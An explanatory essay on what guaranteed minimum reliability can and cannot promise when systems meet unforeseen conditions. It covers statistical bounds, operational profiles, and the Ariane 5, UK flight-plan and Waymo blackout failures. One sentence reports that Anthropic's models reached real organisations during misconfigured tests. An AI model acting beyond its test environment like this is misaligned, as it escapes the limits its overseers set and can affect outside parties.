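# Trusting algorithms with unanticipated errors when only a minimum level of reliability is guaranteed

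## What does a guaranteed minimum level of reliability promise?

A guaranteed minimum level of reliability is a stated bound on how often, or how badly, an algorithm fails, together with the conditions under which the bound holds. Engineers have long worked with such bounds for aircraft controls, reactor protection and telephone switching, and researchers now try to set them for machine-learning systems. Every such bound rests on situations that somebody tested or reasoned about, but an algorithm in use also runs into situations that nobody considered. The errors it makes there are unanticipated, meaning that nobody took their kind or cause into account when specifying the system, testing it or arguing that it was safe.

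A hypothetical parcel depot buys a sorting machine in which a camera photographs each parcel, software reads the postcode, and an arm pushes the parcel into one of forty chutes. The supplier certifies that the machine sends at most one parcel in 1,000 down the wrong chute. The certificate applies indoors, at belt speeds up to two metres a second, to parcels under 30 kg with a printed label. For a year, the machine's error rate stays well below the certified limit. Then a clothing retailer starts posting its orders in mirror-finish foil bags. The bags are light and carry printed labels, so they meet every condition on the certificate, but the supplier never tested the machine with them. Despite the certificate and a year of good results, the depot manager doesn't know how the machine will handle the bags.

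### Faults, errors and failures

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) was written to give the field a common vocabulary. It distinguishes three things that everyday speech would call a mistake. A failure is a departure from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of the error.

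Suppose the label-reading software always treats the brightest rectangle in the picture as the label. This rule is a fault, but it stays dormant as long as the label is the brightest thing on the parcel. When a foil bag catches the light, the software reads a reflection and stores a wrong postcode, which is an error. If the arm then pushes the bag into the wrong chute, the machine has failed. Many errors don't cause a failure. For example, if the misread postcode happens to belong to the same chute, the bag still lands where it should.

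Under Avižienis and colleagues' definition, a service that complies with its specification still fails if the specification described the job badly. Failures also differ in their consequences. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, distinguish safe failures, such as a broken train coming to a halt, from unsafe ones.

### Reliability and the operational profile

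The international standards vocabulary *Trustworthiness* (ISO/IEC, 2022) defines reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and "under given conditions". *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) adopts the American national definition, which is the probability of failure-free operation for a specified period "in a specified environment". Both definitions depend on the operating conditions, so a reliability figure is meaningless unless those conditions are stated.

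Software engineers fill it with an operational profile, the probability distribution of the situations a system meets in use. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, described it as a specification of a program's inputs and their relative frequencies. The probability of failure on the next demand is then a weighted sum, which Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, writes in essentially this form:

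P(failure) = Σ P(x) · F(x)

Here P(x) is the probability that the next situation is x, and F(x) is 1 if the system fails on x and 0 otherwise. If we group situations into kinds, F becomes the failure rate within each kind. Some invented figures for the sorting machine illustrate the effect of the weighting.

| Kind of parcel | Failures per 1,000 of this kind | Share at depot A | Share at depot B |
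|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 0.2 | 80% | 70% |
| Padded bags | 2 | 19% | 20% |
| Cardboard tubes | 20 | 1% | 10% |
| Failures per 1,000 parcels overall | | 0.74 | 2.54 |

The same machine with the same software meets its minimum at depot A and misses it by a wide margin at depot B, where a poster printer is the main customer. The effect is just as large in real systems. Zhao reports that GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024, scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. If four out of five of a user's questions resembled the easier set and the rest resembled the harder one, the weighted average would be about 84% correct answers. If the proportions were reversed, it would be about 62%.

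A reliability figure weights faults by how often they cause failures under the profile, so it is not a count of faults. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM software products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused trouble, on average, once in roughly 5,000 years. Removing a hundred such faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 a year, while removing one fault that causes trouble every five years lowers it by 0.2. A very reliable program can therefore contain many dormant faults, and it stays reliable only while the situations that trigger them stay rare.

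An operational design domain is the stated set of conditions in which the makers intend a system to work. The term is most familiar from self-driving cars. The parcel machine's domain is the list on its certificate (indoors, up to two metres a second, under 30 kg, printed label). The domain determines which situations count, but not how often each one comes up, which the profile gives. The two depots therefore have the same domain but different profiles. For vehicles, Zhao insists that an assessor needs probabilities within the domain, not just a list of possible scenarios.

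### Robustness and safety

Robustness is the degree to which performance holds when conditions differ from those of the test. This seems to be what the depot manager needs, but the definitions don't settle which conditions count. ISO/IEC define robustness as the ability to maintain performance "under a variety of circumstances", and their note on the source records that an earlier standard had "any" instead of "a variety of". The change is sensible, but it leaves open which circumstances are included. The textbook chapter *Safety* raises the same problem by asking "Robust against what?" It gives the usual formal definition, which requires that for a model f and an input x, every input x′ within a distance ε of x yields the same output. Someone has to choose how to measure that distance, and if the measure covers only blur and tilt, a model can meet the definition and still misread a reflection.

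Measurements of robustness have the same limit. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with software tools. They made tools time out, reordered data fields and reworded instructions, then divided the success rate under each disturbance by the success rate without it. A ratio near one is evidence of robustness only to the disturbances tested. They treat robustness as one dimension of reliability, separate from raw capability, and across 15 models they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. They also say that a less capable system can be highly reliable "within its envelope".

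Safety concerns harm, so a system can be more reliable but less safe, or the reverse. *Safety* uses the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's example of a pressure tank of flammable gas. Thicker walls make the tank more reliable because it bursts less often, but when it does burst, the pressure is higher and the damage greater. A relief valve makes even a thin-walled tank safer. In the depot, a machine that stops for every doubtful parcel may be unreliable but perfectly safe. ISO/IEC also tie safety to conditions, defining it as the absence of danger to life, health, property or the environment "under defined conditions".

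### Three kinds of guaranteed minimum

The supplier's figure of one in 1,000 could be based on a statistical bound from tests, a worst-case proof or compliance with a standard, and a buyer who sees only the figure cannot tell which.

A statistical bound comes from running the system on a sample of situations and counting failures. Musa and Ackerman's model statement is that, with a stated confidence, the software has a probability of at least 0.995 of running for 1,000 hours of processor time without failure in an environment defined by probabilities. The 0.995 is the minimum reliability claimed for the software, and the confidence is a measure of how strong the evidence for that claim is. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, such a statement is worthless unless the testers draw their cases at random from the operational profile, the test rig reproduces the real environment, the check that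 separates success from failure is itself right, and the future resembles the past. A stricter bound also requires more tests.

Tests that measure reliability differ in purpose from tests that hunt for faults. Zhao compares the first to a driving examination, which follows a protocol that resembles ordinary driving, and the second to a driving lesson, in which the instructor makes the pupil repeat the hard manoeuvres. A supplier who tests the machine only on crumpled and wet labels learns a lot about its faults but, without a statistical correction, little about its failure rate. A supplier who runs only ordinary traffic learns about the failure rate but little about the faults. The National Academies ask that the population behind a test include rare and exceptional cases as well as typical ones, each at its true frequency. Drawing parcels from a live belt achieves this for whatever is on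 the belt, including oddities that no one could have predicted and that a written profile would therefore leave out.

Even with a perfect sample, the bound limits only the average failure rate. If the overall failure rate is at most p and one kind of parcel makes up a share s of the traffic, the failure rate for that kind can be as high as p/s. With a bound of one in 1,000, the machine could misdirect a tenth of the tubes at depot A if they make up 1% of the traffic. It could fail on every parcel of a kind rarer than one in 1,000 and still meet the bound.

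In a worst-case proof, an engineer states some assumptions and derives, without using frequencies, that a certain failure cannot happen while they hold. For the sorting machine, a proof might show that the arm never swings while somebody's hand is in its path, provided that a light barrier detects the hand within ten milliseconds and the arm's brake works. The proof doesn't depend on what the parcels are like, so it applies equally to foil bags and boxes. But it doesn't show that the assumptions are true. Foil could reflect the beam back to the sensor, so that the barrier fails to detect a hand. Bloomfield and Rushby consider identifying what a design assumes about its environment one of the most fault-prone parts of engineering, and *Safety* also points to incomplete requirements and behaviour that the formal model does not capture. Nor does a proof give the probability that its assumptions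 hold in use, which is called the guarantee's assumption coverage.

Compliance with a standard is mostly evidence of how people developed the system. *Safety* describes safety certification standards as prescribing process steps and documentation, including an analysis of hazards and a record of what the developers did about each one. Some standards grade systems by level. Bloomfield and Rushby match the lower levels of the aviation standard DO-178C and the industrial standard IEC 61508 to failure rates of roughly one in a thousand to one in a million, though they call this allocation speculative. A system can also meet a standard without anyone having measured its failure rate. No method of hazard analysis guarantees a complete list, so a supplier can follow every step in good faith and still miss a hazard.

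### Four kinds of surprise

Surprises differ as much as guarantees do, and the depot could suffer any of four.

A known condition can turn out to be more common than expected, as with the poster printer's tubes. The supplier tested tubes, so the errors they cause are not strictly unanticipated, and only the frequency of tubes is new. Someone who has the failure rate for each kind of parcel can quickly recompute the overall failure rate, but someone who has only the certificate can't.

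An unlisted condition can arise inside the operational design domain, as the foil bags do. The guarantee still applies under the certificate's wording, although none of the evidence behind it involved such a bag. More generally, Avižienis and colleagues point out that a dependability specification, which names the expected classes of fault and the environment of use, can contain omissions in both.

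A condition can also lie outside the domain. Suppose that during building work the depot moves the belt to an open loading bay, where low sun falls across the camera. The certificate no longer applies, so the supplier has broken no commitment if the machine goes wrong. The machine keeps sorting, and unless a person or a sensor checks the light, nothing signals that the guarantee has lapsed.

Finally, components that each work as specified can interact harmfully. Suppose the reader sends every unread parcel round the loop again, and the belt controller speeds up, within the permitted two metres a second, whenever the loop fills. The higher speed blurs the pictures slightly, so the reader leaves a few more parcels unread, still within its specification. The loop fills further, the belt stays at top speed, and parcels begin to slide off at the bend onto a walkway, injuring someone. The machine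 still meets its certified minimum, because no parcel has gone down the wrong chute. Bloomfield and Rushby call such events system failures, count the Boeing 737 MAX crashes among them, and trace many to people who drew the boundary of the system too narrowly.

The depot manager has to decide what to do about the foil bags before there is any evidence on them. Avižienis and colleagues define trust as accepted dependence, and they measure dependence by how far one system lacks the means to tolerate another's failures. If the manager sends home the clerk who checks the chutes, the depot trusts the machine with foil bags, whatever anyone there believes about it. The certificate alone isn't enough to show whether that is wise, since a machine with an error rate of one in 1,000 could still fail on every foil bag. Yet few people would be as wary of this machine as of one that had never passed a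 test. Reading a crumpled label in poor light may take the same ability as reading a foil bag, and a supplier careful enough to earn the certificate may also have been careful about things it doesn't cover. But the good record may also come entirely from boxes. This leaves open whether meeting the minimum is evidence about how the machine handles surprises, and if so, how strong that evidence is.

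## What has happened when well-tested systems met conditions nobody had planned for?

The foil bags at the parcel depot are invented, but real systems have also met conditions nobody had planned for, and official inquiries have reconstructed some of these incidents in detail. A rocket component, a flight-plan processor and a fleet of driverless taxis all had good records before they failed. In each case, what the record consisted of largely explains why it gave no sign of the coming failure.

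### Ariane 5 flight 501

The European rocket Ariane 5 first flew on 4 June 1996. About 40 seconds after the ignition sequence began, it veered off course, broke up and exploded. In *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, Lions (1996) and the inquiry board he chaired traced the loss to a number too large for the space the software allowed for it.

The number arose in the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and motion. It sends the results to the main computer, which steers the engine nozzles. Engineers had taken this unit from the earlier Ariane 4 almost unchanged, and its software had worked well there. The hardware had also passed rigorous environmental tests under conditions beyond those they expected on Ariane 5.

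Before lift-off, the unit has to work out which way is down and which way is north. This alignment calculation is useless once the rocket is moving, yet on Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. This allowed controllers who halted the countdown in the last few seconds to restart it without waiting 45 minutes or more for a fresh alignment, which they did once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need the feature. The project kept it anyway, and the board presumed this was because changing software that worked seemed unwise.

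During those 40 seconds the software repeatedly converted a value related to the rocket's horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. A larger value triggers an exception, the software's signal that an operation has no valid result. The engineers had identified seven variables that might overflow and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to keep the computer's workload below a target of 80%, reasoning that physics limited these values or that the safety margin was large. This reasoning held for the velocity value on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast.

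In the notation of the previous section, F(x) had always been 1 for any flight on which the value grew too large. The probability of such a flight was zero on Ariane 4's trajectories, so a thousand more successful Ariane 4 flights wouldn't have revealed the problem. On a normal Ariane 5 launch, the value was almost certain to grow too large.

The backup unit overflowed first and shut itself down. The active unit, with identical hardware and software, did the same less than a tenth of a second later. It then sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which treated them as flight data and swung the nozzles to their limits to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, and the air tore the boosters from the main stage.

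The overflow alone need not have destroyed the rocket. The specification required the unit to stop its processor after any exception. This makes sense if the cause is a random hardware failure, because the twin unit is probably healthy, but a design error is present in both units. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several supposedly separate components fail for the same reason, and this one shut down "two still healthy critical units of equipment". Lions blamed the Ariane programme's culture of addressing only random hardware failures, and the view that software is correct until shown to be at fault. The board preferred to assume that software is faulty until the best available methods show that it is correct.

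A ground test with simulated flight signals would have exposed the fault. But the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit against it. Simulations of the complete flight could also have exposed the fault, but in 1992 the project decided to use a software model in them instead of the real unit, partly because the unit should already have been fully qualified on its own. The board accepted the project's arguments as technically valid, but it saw a definite risk in assuming that separate qualification, or use on Ariane 4, had validated the unit for a different rocket.

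Its recommendations included switching off the alignment function at lift-off, testing the whole system with real equipment and realistic trajectories, and searching the code for implicit assumptions about the values it would receive. It also recommended that no sensor stop sending its best estimate. That last rule would help even when nobody had foreseen the exception, unlike a patch for one overflow.

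### The UK flight-plan failure of 2023

Airlines must file a plan for every flight through controlled airspace. In the UK, a system called FPRSA-R extracts the British part of each route and passes it on for display to air traffic controllers. NERL, the country's main provider of air traffic services, introduced the system in 2018 and reported that it had successfully processed over 15 million plans. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) describes how a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris stopped the system on the morning of 28 August 2023.

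The plan complied with international rules. Eurocontrol, which distributes flight plans in Europe, added extra waypoints to the route, as it routinely does. FPRSA-R found the point where the aircraft would enter UK airspace and then searched for the exit point. It accepted only waypoints that also appeared in the airline's original plan, so it rejected the first two candidates, which Eurocontrol had added. The third was Deauville in France, whose code is DVL. The original plan also contained the code DVL, but there it stood for Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The system therefore matched the exit to a waypoint that the aircraft would pass long before it entered UK airspace.

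When FPRSA-R received this impossible route, it disconnected itself, as designed, to keep corrupt data from reaching the controllers. The backup took over, received the same plan and disconnected itself too, about 20 seconds after the plan first arrived. The two systems had separate power supplies, data feeds and equipment rooms, but they ran the same software on the same type of hardware. NERL and the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, said the backup was mainly for hardware and interface failures. Ariane's backup, 27 years earlier, had also been intended for hardware failures.

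Staff could still type in plans by hand, but only about 60 an hour, compared with the usual 800 in a busy period. The controllers' system held four hours of processed data, which gave them some time, but the data went out of date as flights changed. From 11:00 NERL restricted traffic, first to 360 flights an hour and by 13:00 to 30. Nobody reported a safety incident as a direct result. Cancellations and delays affected over 700,000 passengers, including roughly 300,000 whose flights were cancelled and 95,000 who waited more than three hours. The review panel estimated the total cost at between £75 million and £100 million.

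An interaction between two components, both working as designed, made the repair much harder. A message switch sends plans to FPRSA-R and removes each one from its queue only after FPRSA-R has processed it. FPRSA-R never finished processing the Paris plan, so the plan stayed at the head of the queue. Whenever engineers restored the connection, the switch sent the plan again and FPRSA-R stopped again. It was a public holiday, and the engineer who could carry out a full restart was on call at home and needed an hour and a half to reach the site. More than four hours passed before anyone called Frequentis Comsoft, whose engineers then found the solution in about 30 minutes.

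Both companies told the panel that they couldn't reasonably have identified these circumstances in advance. The failure did require an unusual coincidence. Two waypoints on either side of the UK shared a code, the one near the exit point appeared only in Eurocontrol's version of the plan, and the exit point itself was missing from the original. But the aviation industry knew that over 3,000 waypoints shared their codes with others, and NERL's design document had specified software that could handle duplicates. The coding was more complex than expected, the programmers missed the necessary logic, and neither company found the omission in testing. Duplicate codes had therefore been anticipated, but nobody foresaw that a single pair could stop all automatic processing in the country.

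In June 2024 NERL ran the Paris plan through the original 2018 version of the software. That version also lacked the logic for duplicates, but it had a separate check, which NERL hadn't known about, that would have caught the nonsensical result. The software would then have sent this one plan to a member of staff and carried on with the rest, avoiding a nationwide failure. Frequentis Comsoft largely rewrote the software in 2021 to support a change in airspace, and the new version no longer had the check.

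This finding also makes the figure of 15 million weaker evidence. If the count goes back to 2018, part of it belongs to an earlier, more tolerant program that was no longer in use by 2023. Even a clean record for a single version would have shown only how often a plan fails, not how much damage one failed plan can do.

NERL defended the decision to stop, arguing that the software couldn't tell whether one plan was bad or many were, and that stopping at least raised an alarm. The panel still held that the design should have set the offending plan aside, and Frequentis Comsoft agreed, with hindsight, that the backup should never have received data that had just stopped the main system. NERL installed filters to prevent a repeat of the same circumstances, then a permanent software fix. After the 2024 tests, the UK Civil Aviation Authority went further and committed to ensuring that FPRSA-R could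 keep running when it met processing errors that nobody had specified.

### Waymo and the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark along major roads. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had hundreds of driverless taxis in the city. By its own count, the company had driven more than 100 million fully autonomous miles, and it later told city supervisors that its cars had 88% fewer crashes involving serious injury in San Francisco than human drivers. Neither figure measures how often its cars block a street.

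Waymo had prepared for dark traffic lights. Its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker for confirmation before they cross. The company had added these checks as a precaution during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. On the day of the blackout, the cars crossed over 7,000 dark signals by Waymo's count, but they sent so many requests that the remote staff fell behind, and some cars stood at junctions waiting for an answer.

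Delays in a queue like this can grow sharply with little warning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the staff can answer 100 requests a minute. At 90 requests a minute, a car waits a few seconds. At 110, the backlog grows by ten every minute, so after an hour a new request has 600 ahead of it and waits six minutes. Smaller power cuts would never have exposed this problem, because they kept demand below the limit.

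At a hearing in March 2026, reported by The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo disclosed that it had about 70 remote assistants, based in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. Just over 800 of its cars had entered the blackout area. They managed well at first, but problems increased towards the evening. Waymo's data showed 1,593 stoppages. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but only about 800 cars were in the area, so its figure must count stoppages, including repeat stops by the same car. The stoppage count can't be combined with the 7,000 crossings to give a failure rate, because a car might stall at a signal and cross it later.

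A stationary car was probably safe enough for its passengers, but it could be dangerous for other people. According to SFCTA, at least three of the cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters at two fires, including the substation fire. In at least 63 cases somebody had to retrieve a car by hand. The surge in requests also slowed Waymo's hotline for emergency crews, which city staff called 31 times, once waiting 53 minutes. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that in January a Waymo representative told the state regulator that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances".

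Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. That seems right for each car on its own, but the cars also affected each other. Stanford CIS, a centre for law and technology, points out in a commentary that some robotaxis were blocking others, so somebody might have to free particular cars before others could move. One car's chance of getting stuck depended on how many others were already stuck, and a reliability figure averaged over miles that cars drove separately doesn't capture that.

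Waymo has since given its cars information about regional power cuts. Its director of product management said in ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) that the cars no longer need to consult remote staff at dark signals during these cuts. This removes one source of sudden demand on the staff, but they might still be unable to cope if hundreds of cars needed help at once in an earthquake or a flood. The company declined to tell the supervisors when it would expand its capacity to respond. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Koopman argued that regulators should now require proof that the cars can handle an earthquake.

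After gridlock involving Waymo cars during the Fourth of July celebrations in 2026, San Francisco's mayor asked for statewide standards for major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). In August, the state regulator still approved wider Waymo service around San Francisco and Los Angeles and new service in Sacramento and San Diego (Sinkewicz, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*, 2026).

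Floods and roadworks led to more serious restrictions. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were driving into flooded streets, and recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June over ramp closures and construction zones. In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from the state's freeways after they again entered construction zones, despite corrective measures taken after similar incidents in May. Fixing how the cars respond to dark traffic signals was unlikely to prevent any of these problems.

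### Common causes and missing successes

In all three cases, someone already had the relevant information. The Ariane project knew its rocket's trajectory, NERL's design document mentioned duplicate waypoints, and Waymo had instructions for dark signals. The false assumptions were about the conditions in which a component would work: that the rocket would gain speed like its predecessor, that a contradictory flight plan meant corrupt data, and that cars would ask for help a few at a time. In July 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed another false assumption about an environment when it reported that its models had reached real organisations during misconfigured tests.

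The fallbacks were all suited to problems that affected one unit at a time, such as a broken computer, a handful of rejected plans or an occasional hesitant car, but they failed when the same problem affected every unit at once. In the first two cases, the backup ran the same software as the main system, so a backup with different software might have kept working. Waymo's fallback consisted of people, so it already differed greatly from the cars, and it failed because it lacked capacity.

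Stopping also had very different consequences in each case. A rocket in flight can't pause, so shutting down its guidance destroyed it. Stopping the flight-plan system kept aircraft safe but stranded passengers, and a stopped taxi shifted part of the risk from its occupants to people waiting for ambulances. The evidence also differs in quality, because independent panels examined the first two failures in technical detail, whereas much of the public information about the blackout comes from Waymo.

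These cases don't show how often well-tested systems fail when something unforeseen happens, because people investigate failures, especially expensive ones, and rarely notice successes. Suppose one parcel machine receives 20 new kinds of parcel in a year and mishandles ten of them, while another receives 2,000 and also mishandles ten. Both produce ten incident reports, although the first fails on half of the new kinds and the second on one in 200. We can learn from an accident report that a certain kind of failure is possible and how it happens, but not how often it happens, because nobody has counted the unforeseen situations that passed without incident.

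The 2018 flight-plan software shows how such a success goes unnoticed. If the Paris plan had arrived in 2020, the old check would have sent it to a member of staff, who would have corrected it along with the day's other rejected plans. There would have been no inquiry, and NERL might never have learned that the check existed. It found out only because the later version failed so badly that engineers went back and tested the earlier one. This is the clearest success among these cases, though it happened only in a test.

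Some protective mechanisms worked even on the days of the failures. Ariane's self-destruct system fired correctly when the links between the boosters and the main stage broke. FPRSA-R kept an impossible route away from the controllers, but caused great disruption for everyone else. Neither mechanism had to identify the cause of the problem, because one responded to a broken link and the other to an exit that came before an entry. Their success was limited, since they could only stop something, not do the failed system's job.

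Waymo's figure of 7,000 crossings at dark traffic signals is closer to the missing count of unusual situations, because it includes ones that went well. But the company chose the figure and published it to defend itself, and it had planned for dark signals. To estimate how a system copes with surprises, an operator would have to record unusual situations as they arise, before anyone knows how they will turn out.

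## How is a minimum level of reliability established, and how high can it be set?

Statistical minimums for reliability start from counts of observed failures, such as the ordinary parcels that the depot's sorting machine sends down the wrong chute. Nobody can count the unanticipated situations that the machine has yet to encounter. Even a test with no failures, the best possible result, supports only a limited claim about reliability.

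### The rule of three

Suppose the machine misdirects each parcel with an unknown probability p, independently of the others. It then gets n parcels right in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. If p were 1 in 1,000, a run of 3,000 correct parcels would have a probability of about 5%, and at any higher p it would be less likely still. After such a run, the supplier can claim with 95% confidence that p is below 1 in 1,000. For any number of tests, the bound comes from solving for p:

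(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up slightly. For 99% confidence it becomes 4.6, the logarithm of 100, so Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, gives 4,600 failure-free demands for a bound of 1 in 1,000. He gives 46,000 for 1 in 10,000, since a bound ten times as strict always requires ten times as many tests. He notes that engineers ran a test of the larger size on the reactor shutdown software at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station.

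The rule holds only if the tests are a random sample from the operational profile, success is judged correctly, and the system stays the same. Failing any of these conditions weakens the result, sometimes by an amount we can calculate. If the inspector at the chutes overlooks half of the misdirected parcels, 3,000 tests with no observed errors support only the claim that at most 1 parcel in 500 is misdirected. If the supplier sends the same 300 parcels through ten times and the machine responds identically each time, the 3,000 runs count as 300 tests and support a limit of only 1 in 100.

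If one failure occurs during the tests, the supplier can still make the same claim, but needs about 4,700 parcels instead of 3,000. But suppliers normally repair the faults they find, which changes the system they tested and can introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one. Littlewood's conservative advice is to treat the repaired program as new and count only the failure-free tests since the last repair, so a supplier who repairs the program after it misreads parcel 2,900 would start again from zero.

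As Zhao, Salako and colleagues explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), "95% confidence" means that a system worse than the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of passing. This is easily misread as a 95% chance that a system that passes meets the bound. Suppose ten of 100 machines are flawless and the other 90 fail slightly more often than the bound of 1 in 1,000. After 3,000 parcels each, all ten flawless machines have a clean record, but so do four or five of the others, so nearly a third of the machines that pass are worse than the bound.

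### Why testing cannot show one failure in a billion hours

The most critical functions of an airliner are usually required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years. Each aircraft has many critical systems, so the overall chance would be higher.

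The rule of three would require three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years, for 95% confidence. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), calculated how long testers would wait, on average, to see a single failure. A system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight has a mean time to failure of ten billion hours. The wait is 114,155 years with ten copies on test, and 114 years with 10,000. Bloomfield and Rushby get roughly the same figure, 115,000 years, for a single copy because their limit, one in a billion per hour, is ten times less strict.

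Repairing faults as they appear doesn't solve this problem. Reliability growth models extrapolate from the whole history of failures and repairs, so testers can also use evidence from earlier versions. Butler and Finelli applied one to an experimental program whose failure rate per input had dropped from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aviation requirement after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years. Testers find the faults that cause the most frequent failures first, so each remaining fault takes longer to find and removing it improves reliability less. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from a command and control system, testers had run the software for 22 times its estimated mean time to failure by the 40th failure, and for 70 times by the 130th.

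Testing faster than real time helps only with some systems. An aircraft's controls process perhaps ten inputs a second, so testing them at a tenth of a second per input would take as long as the flight itself. If a system received one input a day, testing at the same speed would cut Butler and Finelli's expected wait to 1.3 years. This partly explains why statistical testing is feasible for a reactor protection system, which has to act only on rare demands, but not for a flight control system. The targets for protection systems are also lower. The original requirement for Sizewell B was one failure in 10,000 demands. According to Littlewood, experts agreed that the evidence justified a claim of only 1 in 1,000, and a re-examination of the wider safety case showed that this was enough.

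Littlewood and Strigini put the limits of a clean record in a simple form. They imagine an observer who has no prior belief about a system and watches it run for t₀ hours without failure. This observer's probability that it will run for another t hours without failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, the result is one half, so a year without failure gives even odds of a second such year, but 90% confidence for only about the next 40 days. An observer who wants even odds of a billion failure-free hours must first observe a billion. In one of their examples, the observer wants an even chance of a million failure-free hours but can test for only a thousand, and so must already have essentially all of the confidence before the test begins.

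Software may still be that reliable. Littlewood stresses that the limits concern what anyone can demonstrate before a system enters service, and he points to modern airliners whose later safety records supported their makers' claims. A system may therefore be far more reliable than its guaranteed minimum. Someone who relies only on the minimum will sometimes reject a very good system because nobody had time to prove how good it was.

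### The driverless-car mileage problem, ten years on

The research organisation RAND applied the rule of three to driverless cars. American roads see roughly one death per 100 million miles. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) calculated that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were at least as safe as human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would take more than 12 years to do this. In *Driving to Safety*, the report behind this estimate, Kalra and Paddock found that some demonstrations would take hundreds of billions of miles, and concluded that test-driving alone couldn't provide enough evidence. Paddock said in Automotive Fleet that no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles, and that even ten million wouldn't support statistical conclusions.

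By June 2026 Waymo alone had driven 271.3 million miles without anyone at the wheel, just short of the RAND figure. But that figure applies only if there are no deaths. *Data*, a news report from Arizona, describes a September 2025 crash in which a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo car, fell, and was killed by another car. Whoever was at fault, one death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Waymo also changed its software over those miles, so a strict count would start again with each version. Its safety figures cover only surface streets, whereas the American death rate includes motorways. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that the company doesn't yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

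Assessors need far less mileage to estimate the rate of more common kinds of crash. Waymo calculates that its cars have 0.01 crashes with serious injury or death per million miles, against 0.21 for human drivers on comparable streets. That is the company's own analysis, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, has also studied about 50 million of its miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the institute's results as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. An assessor can now make a well-supported claim about ordinary crashes but not yet about deaths, so the same mileage supports very different minimums for different harms.

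### Adding what the assessor already knows

In the example of the 100 machines, the meaning of a clean record depended on how many machines were good to begin with. Bayesian inference accounts for this. Before the tests, the assessor states a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and then updates it with the results. But hardly anyone can justify a complete distribution. Assessors often choose a mathematically convenient curve, and Zhao and colleagues warn that its shape can add assumptions the assessor never meant to make. With no failures in the data, these assumptions may largely determine the answer.

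Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less from the assessor, who might say only, "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000." Infinitely many distributions fit that statement. The method uses the one that gives the lowest final confidence in the claim, so all the others would give at least as much.

Zhao and colleagues prove that the worst case puts all the probability on just two failure rates. When the tests are free of failures, it's easy to see which. Write θ for the prior confidence, ε for the failure rate it refers to, and p for the less strict bound the assessor wants to claim. The favourable 80% sits at ε exactly, because good systems are then as likely as possible to fail a test, and passing counts least in their favour. The other 20% sits just above p, where a system is bad enough to break the claim but has the best chance of slipping through the tests.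 After n tests without failure, the lowest possible confidence that the failure rate is at most p is

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

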